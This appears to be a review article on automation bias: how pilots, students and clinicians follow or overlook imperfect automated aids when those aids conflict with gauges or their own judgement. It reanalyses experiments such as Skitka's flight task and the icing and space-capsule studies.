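# Human reliance on imperfect automated aids that conflict with other cues

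## What does it mean for an automated aid to conflict with other cues?

An automated aid is a system that reports, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the final decision to a person. Examples include engine alarms in a cockpit, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a language model that someone asks for a second opinion. These aids are usually right but sometimes wrong, and the people who use them mostly have other evidence. Since the 1980s, psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied what people do when an aid conflicts with that evidence.

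In a hypothetical case, the pilot of a twin-engine aircraft sees a message on a monitor that engine 1 has failed. The gauges for engine 1 look normal, but those for engine 2 show falling oil pressure and rising temperature. The monitor is the automated aid. The gauges are *other cues*, a term that covers everything else the pilot could go on, including a vibration in her seat and her memory that engine 2 ran hot on the previous flight. The pilot decides what to do, and if she shuts down the working engine, she may have no thrust.

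The story does not show which engine has failed. The monitor may use a sensor that has no gauge, or the gauges may be faulty. A conflict is a disagreement between sources of evidence, whereas an error is a mismatch between a source and the engine's actual state. Either can occur without the other. For example, if the monitor and the gauges share a broken sensor, they are all wrong but do not conflict.

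### Four cases and two errors

Ignoring engine 2 for now, we can treat the monitor as a simple alarm for engine 1. It can warn of a real failure, or warn when the engine is sound (a false alarm). It can also give no warning when the engine is sound, as on nearly every flight, or give no warning when the engine fails (a miss). An aid that diagnoses can also detect a real failure but name the wrong part, as happened in the story.

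An automated aid can lead people to make one kind of error by giving a wrong message and another by wrongly staying silent. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, the psychologist Linda Skitka calls it a *commission error* when people follow a wrong directive or warning without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. An *omission error* occurs when people miss a problem because the aid didn't detect it. The pilot who follows the monitor's message and shuts down engine 1, when engine 2 has failed, makes a commission error. If the monitor had stayed silent and she had flown on while the needles for engine 2 moved into the red, she would have made an omission error. Silence can conflict with a gauge just as a message can, because when an alarm that catches most failures doesn't sound, the pilot has some reason to think that all is well.

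Commission and omission errors need different kinds of proof. A commission error means following an aid's wrong directive, so it can occur only with an aid. But people also overlook red needles when they have no aid. To show that an aid's silence contributed to an omission, an experimenter has to compare people with and without the aid on the same events. Skitka did this with 80 undergraduates in a simplified flight task of 100 events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that failed to announce six of the events, and the other half had no aid.

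Both definitions require that other cues were available. If the cockpit had no gauges, a pilot who shut down the wrong engine on the monitor's advice would have acted on bad information, but she would not have followed the monitor over a conflicting cue. Skitka's experiment met this condition by design, because she told participants that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives and that the gauges were always accurate. The condition is harder to apply outside the laboratory. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats it as part of the concept, so the same wrong action may count as bias in a pilot whose instruments visibly disagree with the aid but not in a pilot who has no contrary evidence. The paper counts evidence as accessible if a person with the expertise of the role, making the best use of their wits, could recognise that it contradicts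 the aid. Evidence does not qualify if heavy workload or bad design makes it unreasonably hard to reach, as a maintenance log three menus deep would be for a pilot with an engine on fire.

That seems the right reading, but it makes the definition depend on a judgement about how much effort is reasonable. Two researchers who disagree about that will classify the same mistake differently.

### Conflicts seen and unseen

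Suppose the pilot shuts down engine 1, and this is the wrong decision. She may have read the message and reached for the lever without looking at the gauges. Or she may have looked, seen that engine 2 was the one in trouble, and followed the monitor anyway because it had never misled her before. A flight recorder would register the same action either way. The gauges conflicted with the monitor in both cases, but she knew about the conflict only if she looked.

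Jovchevski and colleagues call following an aid in an unseen conflict *weak* automation bias, and following it in a seen conflict *strong* automation bias. They regard the weak form as close to negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference. The difference matters at least as much in practice as it does morally, because a larger or brighter gauge might help a pilot who did not look at it but would do little for one who looked and disbelieved it. Omission errors can also involve either kind of conflict, though the seen kind is less obvious. For example, a pilot may notice a needle in the red but, because no alarm has sounded, conclude that the needle is stuck.

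Different research designs pick up different kinds of conflict. In a flight simulation, a wrong shutdown does not by itself show whether the pilot consulted the gauges. Studies of AI advice often ask people for their own judgement, show them the advice, then let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the first decision was correct, the advice was wrong and the person switched. Where the first decision and the advice agree, researchers can infer nothing about reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, takes a similar measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, counting cases where a correct human judgement gives way to a wrong output from the system. In these studies the other cue is the person's own reading of the case, which they have just written down and can hardly overlook. Such studies therefore miss people who,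 in ordinary work, would accept the advice without reading the case themselves, so comparing error rates from a pathology experiment and a cockpit simulation cannot show whether doctors are more credulous than pilots.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate and base rate

To put numbers on "usually right," suppose the monitor checks engine 1 a thousand times, and the engine has actually failed on 20 of those occasions.

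| | Engine has failed | Engine is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor issues a warning | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Monitor is silent | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is how common failures are (20 in 1,000 occasions, or 2 percent). The *hit rate* is the share of failures that trigger a warning (18 of 20, or 90 percent). The *false alarm rate* is the share of occasions without a failure that trigger a warning (49 of 980, or 5 percent). *Reliability* is the share of all occasions on which the monitor is right (949 of 1,000, or about 95 percent).

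The 95 percent figure is a poor description of the warnings, because only 18 of the 67 are true, roughly one in four. Sound engines are so much more common than failed ones that even a small false alarm rate produces more false warnings than true ones. Silence, on the other hand, is correct 931 times in 933. A disconnected monitor that never issued a warning would be right 98 percent of the time, and so would count as more reliable than the working one. A pilot can therefore learn little from a single reliability figure about how to treat a particular message. How she should combine that message with the gauges is a question for probability theory. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley argued that false alarms commonly lead operators to neglect automated systems, and that false alarms often arise because nobody considered the base rate when setting the alarm's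 threshold.

### Bias, complacency, trust and reliance

The same paper supplied two terms that are still in use. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is relying on it too little. Parasuraman and Riley also used *abuse* to mean automating a job without regard for the people who must then work with the automation. Lee and See (2004) give examples of misuse and disuse in *Trust in Automation*. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their potential benefit.

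*Automation bias* is narrower than misuse. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition refers to a process in which the person uses the aid's output as a mental short cut instead of searching for information. Errors are evidence of this process, but it can also occur without them, since someone who obeys every message without looking will be right most of the time. Later definitions differ, so the term may not have its 1996 meaning in a policy document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a tendency to over-rely on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which fits conflicts the person has seen better than ones they have not. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, include both reduced vigilance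 and, in severe cases, siding with the system against contrary evidence.

*Complacency* concerns monitoring. Wiener described it in 1981 as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion". A pilot who has not checked the engine gauges for twenty minutes because the automated monitor has given no alert is complacent if she should have checked sooner, even if both engines are running perfectly. Judging her complacent therefore requires a standard for how often she should check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), found complacency when people juggle several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. The overlap is clearest in omission errors, where it is hard to tell whether someone failed to monitor or treated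 the lack of an alert as a substitute for checking.

*Trust* is an attitude and *reliance* is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it, since an operator may trust an automated controller and have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on an aid without trusting it much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions. Skitka's participants estimated that about 82 percent of the aid's directives were correct,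 when the true figure was 94 percent, and all of them recalled that the gauges were accurate. On average, they still obeyed most of the directives that the gauges contradicted. An inflated opinion of the aid does not explain this reliance, and a questionnaire about trust would have missed it.

### From the cockpit to AI advice

The vocabulary comes from aviation. Investigators attributed many accidents to human error, so the industry and its regulators pushed for more automation, and computers took over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection. Researchers then began to ask whether the new equipment caused errors of its own. In a 1992 simulation, for example, pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist. Medicine later adopted computer aids for prescribing drugs and reading scans. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in clinical tasks that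 people performed one at a time, so the earlier account, which focused on busy operators with divided attention, was too narrow.

Research on AI advice addresses the same questions in partly different terms. *Over-reliance* now usually means accepting incorrect advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice, as in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats these as new names for the older terms misuse and disuse, but they are not quite the same. People learn whether advice was correct only afterwards, so its correctness does not settle whether they relied on it too much given what they knew at the time.

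### Being wrong and being irrational

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) shows how easily the two questions can be confused. It defines misuse as relying on an aid when a rational decision maker would ignore it because ignoring it would bring greater gains or smaller losses. But it measures misuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid has erred, and disuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid is correct. In an experiment in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, these probabilities were 0.27 and 0.13, and the paper concludes that the students misused the aid more than they disused it.

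If a student is right seven times in ten on her own, her aid is right nine times in ten, and she cannot tell the aid's good answers from its bad ones, her best policy is to follow it every time. She then errs exactly when the aid errs, so she scores 1 for misuse and 0 for disuse. The measure therefore rates her as the worst possible misuser, even though she has not misused the aid under the definition.

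Skitka could call following the gauges "the rational response" because her participants knew that the gauges were perfect. Few people have a perfect gauge at work. The pathologist's own reading and the pilot's sense of a vibration are also fallible, and a person who doubts their own reading may have good grounds to follow the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues give two replies to this objection to their category of strong automation bias. First, they argue that overtrust is a mismatch between trust and what the system can do. Checking whether decisions were right or wrong reveals this mismatch, so a user's confidence in their own judgement has no bearing on it. Second, they describe a loan officer who is unsure of his own favourable view of an applicant and defers to a scoring system, although he knows that its training data contain too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's.

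The loan officer is a convincing case of overtrust because he had a reason for doubt and ignored it. The argument from outcomes is weaker. If one bad result were enough to show overtrust, nobody could properly trust any aid that is ever wrong. The paper also accepts that deference may be rational where a system clearly outperforms people and checking it would take unreasonably long. In its main empirical example, an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts dropped their own estimate for the AI's in 67 cases. They replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38 of these cases and improved their estimate in the other 29. That split could easily be chance, and it does not establish that switching was a bad policy, let alone that the experts should have known it was.

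Some philosophers use "bias" neutrally, for any assumption that helps a mind cope with incomplete evidence, and others reserve it for systematic departures from a genuine norm. Calling a pilot biased is a criticism only in the second sense, and the critic must then say what the norm is. A person can also avoid error without meeting the norm. Dzindolet and colleagues report a study in which 67 percent of students chose to ignore an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Some of them may have done well afterwards by luck, but that would not have made their choice more reasonable.

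## How often do people follow a wrong aid or miss what it fails to report?

Jovchevski and colleagues began their 2026 account of the evidence for automation bias with a 1992 flight simulation in which an engine was on fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the other one. They report that 75 percent of the pilots followed the advice, although cockpit indicators contradicted it, compared with 25 percent of pilots with a traditional checklist who shut down the wrong engine. This difference comes from very few crews, so later experiments are a better guide to how common these errors are.

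### An engine fire and three checklists

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two electronic checklists with a traditional paper one, which served as the control. Accident investigators had cited improper checklist use in several recent crashes, and a computer can keep track of the items a crew skips. With one electronic design, the crew had to acknowledge each completed item by hand. With the more automated design, the computer sensed which items were complete and marked them itself. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, appear to describe the same simulation.

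Twelve crews from one airline took part. If Degani and Palmer divided them equally among the three checklists, each checklist had four crews, and the error rates of 75 and 25 percent represent three crews and one crew. If the type of checklist made no difference, and four of the eight crews using these two checklists were going to make the error anyway, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, nearly half the time.

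Later accounts also differ about what was counted. Jovchevski and colleagues describe pilots who shut down the wrong engine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press article, gives the 75 percent for crews and says only that they shut down "an engine". The difference between pilots and crews matters because a crew decides together, so counting its members separately makes the sample look larger without adding independent decisions.

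Mosier and colleagues also drew a broader conclusion than the one their study became known for. They compared crews who carried out steps from memory with crews who read them from the list, and judged that working from memory discourages people from gathering information, just as relying on an electronic checklist does. If they are right, a well-drilled routine that involves no computer has the same main danger as the automated checklist. The simulation gives good reason to suspect that automated advice can lead crews to shut down the wrong engine, but it cannot establish how often this happens.

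### One hundred events with and without an aid

A much firmer estimate comes from the experiment with 80 students that Skitka described to NASA. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported it the following year. Each student worked alone at a computer through eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The main task was to use a joystick to keep a moving circle aligned with a symbol for the aircraft. The student also had to press one button when a square crossing a map passed a red triangle, and another when it passed a blue one. When the needle on any of four gauges entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button, or a reset button if three needles entered red zones together.

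Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. It failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Skitka had warned the students of both kinds of failure and told them that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Of the 39 whose results Skitka plotted, one followed none and nine followed all six.

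Still, the group with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka reported the scores for the 88 ordinary events and for all 100, and the other scores were calculated from hers by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
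| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.08 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The table helps to settle an inconsistency in the NASA report, which at one point gives the students with the aid 65 percent accuracy on the six unannounced events. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41 percent, so their accuracy was 59 percent. Aviation Today also gave a 41 percent miss rate in its article on the journal version, and the overall score of 88.67 is consistent only with an average of 2.44. The 65 percent probably comes from the neighbouring result, which is that the students followed wrong directives in 3.92 of six cases, or 65 percent.

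Two entries for the unaided group need some caution. These students caught 97 percent of the six unannounced events but responded correctly to only 82 percent of the 88 ordinary ones. They had no aid, so an aid's silence cannot explain the gap. More lenient scoring may partly explain it, because Skitka counted any response to the six events, even the wrong button, as noticing the event. The comparison between 2.44 and 0.18 is still fair because she scored both groups the same way, but it measures whether students noticed the events, not whether they responded correctly.

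The perfect 6.0 is odder, because people who got 82 percent of ordinary events right are unlikely to have got every one of these right by skill. The scoring probably gave them the points automatically, since people can't follow a wrong directive they never receive.

If the scores are taken at face value, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong, a net gain of 5. The total in the NASA report therefore favors the aid, although the journal abstract states that participants without automation outperformed those with it. The abstract's statement is true of the twelve events on which the aid failed.

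Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. At the rates in the table, each failure did about four times as much harm as each success did good, so the benefit would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about one event in five. This assumes that students would have kept using it the same way, which they might not have, and that every event matters equally. In a real cockpit, an unnoticed engine failure would outweigh many waypoints reported on time.

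### Did the students trust the aid too much?

The students underestimated the aid, and they would not have done better without it. Both findings count against the simple explanation that people make these errors because they think too highly of computers. The students thought that the aid announced only about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, and they similarly underestimated its directives, as the previous section described. Only three of the 40 described it as 100 percent reliable, and even they estimated elsewhere in the questionnaire that it had sometimes failed.

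The underestimate makes the errors harder to explain, because someone who expects almost one directive in five to be wrong has more reason to look at the gauges than someone who knows the true figure. The group with the aid tracked the target with the joystick no better than the group without it, and the two groups reported similar difficulty and effort. These results give no sign that the students were saving attention for the joystick task, which might have justified relying on the aid instead of checking the gauges.

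Students with the aid scored higher in total than those without it, but that doesn't mean they used it well. Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students averaged 88.67, and Skitka remarks on how closely their performance matched the aid's reliability. The match is partly a coincidence, because the students sometimes did check. They lost about five points by not following the aid when it was right, and gained between five and six by not following it when it was wrong. A student who checked the gauge after each message and kept scanning between messages could have beaten both groups. The problem was that students failed to catch the aid's mistakes, not that they chose to use it.

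Differences among the students might still reflect differences in trust, but the NASA report is inconsistent on this point. According to its text, the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the accompanying table shows the opposite. In the table, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid gave inappropriate directives tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. Estimates of how often the aid missed events were also negatively correlated with errors.

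The table is more likely to be right than the text. The text defines perceived reliability by the share of occasions on which the aid failed, so it seems to treat a high estimate of failures as a high opinion of the aid. The table also fits Skitka's other results, because students who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds. She found the overall picture "somewhat contradictory", but the results agree if the signs printed in the table are correct. The estimates may instead have been reversed before the analysis, which would make the table's labels wrong.

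Even on the more likely reading, we can't conclude that scepticism prevented errors. Students who checked the gauges often would have discovered more of the aid's failures, and so estimated a higher number at the end. Careful checking could therefore have produced both their low opinion of the aid and their good performance. The strongest correlation in the table, 0.66, is between commission errors and agreement that the aid allowed the student to off-load responsibility for the task. Students also answered this question after the trials, so those who had made little effort may have been describing what they had done.

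These results don't rule out that trust influences who makes errors, but for the average student, delegation seems a better explanation. People can leave the monitoring to an aid even when they know it is imperfect.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Students in a laboratory have little training and nothing at stake, so professional pilots might behave differently. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported a study of pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

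Aviation Today evidently describes the same study. The flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. When the engine alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire during the flight, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

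On a questionnaire after the trial, the pilots indicated that the alerting message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own standard, then, they could not defend shutting it down as caution, on the grounds that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing one engine unnecessarily. The article also suggests that self-doubt may play a part, because a pilot who has not been following events closely may suppose that he has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong.

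When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to describe how they had made their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been present. Their expectations may have shaped what they perceived at the time, or they may have filled in the gap later, when explaining their decisions. Either way, pilots' recollections are a poor measure of how often they verify a warning. A pilot who acted on a false message could sincerely report that the other instruments had confirmed it, so an incident database built on such reports would undercount commission errors.

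The experimenters also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. They later regrouped the pilots by how accountable each one reported feeling. Those who felt more accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This is weaker evidence than an experimental effect would have been, because conscientious people may both check their instruments and describe themselves as accountable. If so, telling other pilots that they are accountable might not change anything.

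Jovchevski and colleagues also cite the 1998 study's finding that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Perhaps pilots learn to wait for alerts after years of using equipment that almost always gives the necessary ones. The finding suggests that inexperience alone does not explain the laboratory errors.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

The instruments in the student experiment were perfect, but in Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) icing study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, the evidence against the aid was mostly what pilots could feel. Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane stall, meaning that the airflow over that surface breaks down and it loses lift. The correct response depends on where the ice is. Broadly, a pilot lowers the nose if the wing is stalling and raises it if the tailplane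 is, so the correct response to one kind of stall makes the other worse.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots that received 386 responses. Most respondents (93 percent) relied mainly on visual checks to detect and diagnose ice, even though they cannot always see parts of the aircraft, such as the tailplane, from the cockpit. The research group, which included Sarter, was developing an automated system to help pilots with this task.

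Sarter and Schroeder assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a *status display*, which showed where the ice was, and one had a *command display*, which recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced how the airframe and controls shake in icing conditions. There was ice on the wing in eight approaches, ice on the tailplane in eight and no ice in four. The aid's information was right 70 percent of the time.

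Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information from the aid, and 89 percent with inaccurate information. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) attribute the high stall rate with inaccurate information mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though the sensations of movement contradicted it.

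At 70 percent reliability, these rates imply that the aid did more harm than good. Weighting them by how often the information was right and wrong gives a stall rate of about 39 percent, compared with 30 percent for pilots who had no aid. The aid would have needed to be right about 83 percent of the time to match that 30 percent. The calculation is rough because the published chart does not break the rates down by type of ice or display. The students' aid, by contrast, was right on 88 percent of events and improved their total score, even though they followed most of its wrong directives. Whether an aid helps people who often follow its wrong advice can therefore depend on how often it is wrong.

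The pilots were not necessarily irrational. Shaking in the controls is an ambiguous sign, unlike a gauge that is always right. Sarter and Schroeder also found that inaccurate information did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. In those cases the pilots had the least basis for overruling the aid, and some may have followed it because it seemed the better of two doubtful sources. But if they had known that the aid was wrong almost a third of the time, they would have had good reason to give their own sensations more weight.

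### Recommending an action or describing the situation

When the aid was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, and those with the command display did worst. A status display leaves the pilot to work out what to do, which gives them one more chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit.

In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used a simulated military command-and-control task to compare an aid that only organised information with aids that supported decisions to three different degrees. Every aid improved performance when it was accurate. When the aids were wrong, participants made less accurate decisions than people who worked without support, and the loss was greatest with an aid that recommended a specific choice as the best.

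Two experiments with very different tasks agree, which is fair evidence that specific recommendations are riskier than information. But Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference when they had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them. Signs of complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. This may be because even the simplest aid named a specific fault. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis has already made the important mistake, so it may matter little whether the person or the aid chooses the repair.

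An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the reverse pattern. Participants spent more time cross-checking when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. Manzey and colleagues point out that time pressure differed between the conditions and practice had a strong effect, so it is hard to say what caused the extra checking. Having a fixed interval for a veto may have given participants both a reason and the time to check.

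The design advice from the icing study is less settled than the results. In the 2001 paper, Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, recommended choosing according to the situation. A command display may be better when a pilot has to respond to a stall at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions. A status display may be better when there is time to think or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. The later advice seems more sensible, because a status display protects pilots by leaving part of the decision to them, which helps only if they have time to make it.

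### What the rates can and cannot support

None of these experiments gives a general rate at which people follow wrong aids. Manzey and colleagues mention two earlier studies with the same kind of life-support task, where 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 percent did in the other. If the rate can vary this much within one laboratory's simulation, a single percentage for pilots or doctors in general would mean very little.

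The rate also depends on whether researchers count errors or people. In Skitka's experiment, students followed 65 percent of the wrong directives, but 97 percent of the students followed at least one. When a study includes only one wrong message, researchers can report only the share of people who followed it, which is more comparable to the 65 percent than to the 97 percent.

Skitka's participants were undergraduates who took part for course credit. Studies of pilots show that such errors are not limited to students, but the samples are small. The icing study had nine pilots in each group, so a few unusual individuals could change the result considerably, even though each pilot flew repeated approaches.

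It is also unclear how well the results apply to equipment that rarely fails. The aid in Skitka's study failed twelve times in about 67 minutes, whereas a pilot may fly for years without seeing a particular alarm go wrong. Long experience of correct alarms could make people check less, and laboratory studies would then understate how often people err when an aid fails. But pilots have their lives at stake and may take a surprising warning more seriously than a student does. The number of accidents depends on both how often the equipment fails and how people respond, so people could follow every wrong message from a very reliable system and still make few errors in a year.

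Skitka's unaided group provided a comparison for omission errors but not for commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive. The 65 percent is how often students did what the aid wrongly recommended, but it is unclear how many of those button presses were slips they might have made anyway. The result for the false fire warning has the same problem, since no comparison group of pilots flew the same scenario without the message.

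Researchers can make such a comparison if they count the harmful action rather than obedience to the aid, because a pilot can stall an aircraft or shut down the wrong engine without any advice. In the icing study, pilots with no aid stalled in 30 percent of cases, so the wrong information can account for only part of the 89 percent. The crews with paper checklists in the 1992 simulation also show that some people choose the wrong engine unprompted, but there were perhaps four crews in each group, too few to estimate how often this happens. To isolate the effect of *automation*, researchers would also need a control group that received the same wrong advice from a person. Without one, they cannot rule out that part of what they call automation bias is a readiness to follow advice from any source that is usually right.

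## Do people overlook the contradicting cue or discount it?

In Skitka's flight task, students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong directives, even though the gauges were on the same screen and the students knew the gauges were always right. Their button presses do not show whether a student never looked at the relevant gauge, looked at it without taking in what it showed, or noticed that it contradicted the aid and sided with the aid anyway.

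The three explanations predict different results. If people don't check, a record of what they consulted will have gaps, and most errors should disappear when someone shows them the contradicting cue. If they look without seeing, the record will be complete, but they won't pause over the contradicting cue or be able to report it afterwards. If they discount the cue, they will be able to describe the contradiction, and making the cue more visible won't help.

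Looking without seeing only partly fits the earlier division between weak and strong automation bias. Someone who does this is unaware of the conflict, as in the weak form, but is harder to call negligent because she carried out the checks.

### Both sources in plain view

Skitka tested for discounting by making the other cue impossible to overlook. In three questionnaire studies, students read about a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed, and chose which to follow. Seventy students completed the airplane version, which she based on the 1992 checklist simulation. In it, the pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer recommends shutting down engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Before choosing, the students had to show that they understood what each source recommended.

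Each student then made 18 choices. One question, for example, stated that the computer was right 50 percent of the time, the gauges were right 80 percent of the time, and the nearest airport was far away. The highest reliability level was probably 90 percent. The NASA report's descriptions of the method give that figure, as does a sample question from the nuclear study, but the report's overview and one sentence of the airplane results give 99. The discrepancy doesn't affect which source a student should have preferred, because the order of the levels is the same either way.

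Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because she gave both sources the same range of reliabilities, a student with no preference would average zero. The mean was 0.01 in the airplane study, so students chose the computer 50.5 percent of the time. It was −0.01 in a car study with 69 students and 0.04 in a nuclear power plant study with 61 students.

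A mean of zero is weak evidence by itself, since students who chose at random would get the same result. Most choices in the airplane study followed whichever source was more reliable, whether the airport was near or far, which is stronger evidence. When the two sources were equally reliable, the students slightly favored the computer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The students' individual averages in the airplane study clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically prefer automated information and others prefer gauges. But the students may have favoured one source only when the two were equally reliable. With three reliability levels for each source, that was the case in a third of the choices. A student who otherwise always followed the more reliable source would average exactly +0.33 if she always chose the computer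 when they were equal, and −0.33 if she always chose the gauges. Other patterns could also produce these averages.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find. Her results are evidence against the idea that people generally rank computers above gauges. But the questionnaire made discounting unlikely by giving the two reliability percentages together, so a student could answer by picking the larger one. Real users seldom know these figures, and a pilot who overestimates an aid's reliability may discount a gauge that she has read correctly. The studies also couldn't show anyone failing to check, because nobody needed to check. They support that explanation only by elimination, and Skitka did not consider that people might look at a gauge without noticing what it shows.

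### A preference for doing something

Students in the flight task may also have made some of the errors because they preferred acting to waiting, whatever the source of the advice. The aid always prompted them to do something, while the gauges generally indicated that they should do nothing or something else. The airplane questionnaire could not test this explanation, because both sources recommended shutting down an engine.

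In the car study, students imagined driving home late at night. For half of them, the computer reported that the engine had no oil pressure and recommended stopping, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated trouble and the computer found none. Students tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood, even when the less reliable source had reported the problem. In a dangerous neighbourhood, they had no clear preference. In five of the six combinations where one source was more reliable than the other, it made a significant difference which source had reported the problem.

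The nuclear study varied the danger of doing nothing. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of residents, but in half of the choices an overheating reactor could also release radioactivity. Each student reportedly made 18 choices, although the described design, with two reliability levels for each source and two levels of risk, gives only eight. Students averaged +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so in both cases they chose to shut down the reactor a little over two thirds of the time. They preferred a shutdown more strongly when radioactivity could be released.

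Students usually followed the computer when it raised the alarm and usually rejected it when the gauges did. The overall mean was only 0.04 because these two large, opposite effects cancelled out. Most real alarms can only recommend action. An experimenter who studied only such alarms would find that people usually followed the computer and might well call this automation bias, although a gauge would have had the same influence. Some of the errors in the flight task may have the same explanation.

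These results also complicate Skitka's conclusion that people don't discount the other cue. Some of the students in the car study saw both recommendations and both reliabilities, and still sided with the less reliable source. They discounted the better evidence because it implied doing nothing, not because it came from a gauge. This can be sensible if missing a real fault would be worse than stopping unnecessarily.

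### Recording what people check

Manzey and colleagues had more direct evidence, because their simulation hid the other cues until the participant asked for them. Engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system, which automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, a master alarm came on, the aid gave a diagnosis, and the student chose a repair. If the repair was wrong, the warning light stayed red and the student had to keep controlling the system by hand.

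To check the aid's diagnosis, the student clicked on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. The computer logged these clicks. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and harder ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test adjustments to the system. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

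By then, the students had spent a session of about four and a half hours learning to diagnose the faults themselves and had passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses, but the aid made no mistakes during practice.

In the first experiment, 42 of the 56 students had an aid. It gave 18 correct diagnoses over three blocks of 40 minutes and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the wrong advice caused most of the commission errors. Skitka's flight task lacked this comparison for commission errors.

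Incomplete checking explains less than half of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had not completed the necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Students who followed the diagnosis and those who rejected it did not differ significantly in how thoroughly they checked, but they did differ in how long they spent on each reading. Those who rejected it took longer than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who followed it took about as long as usual.

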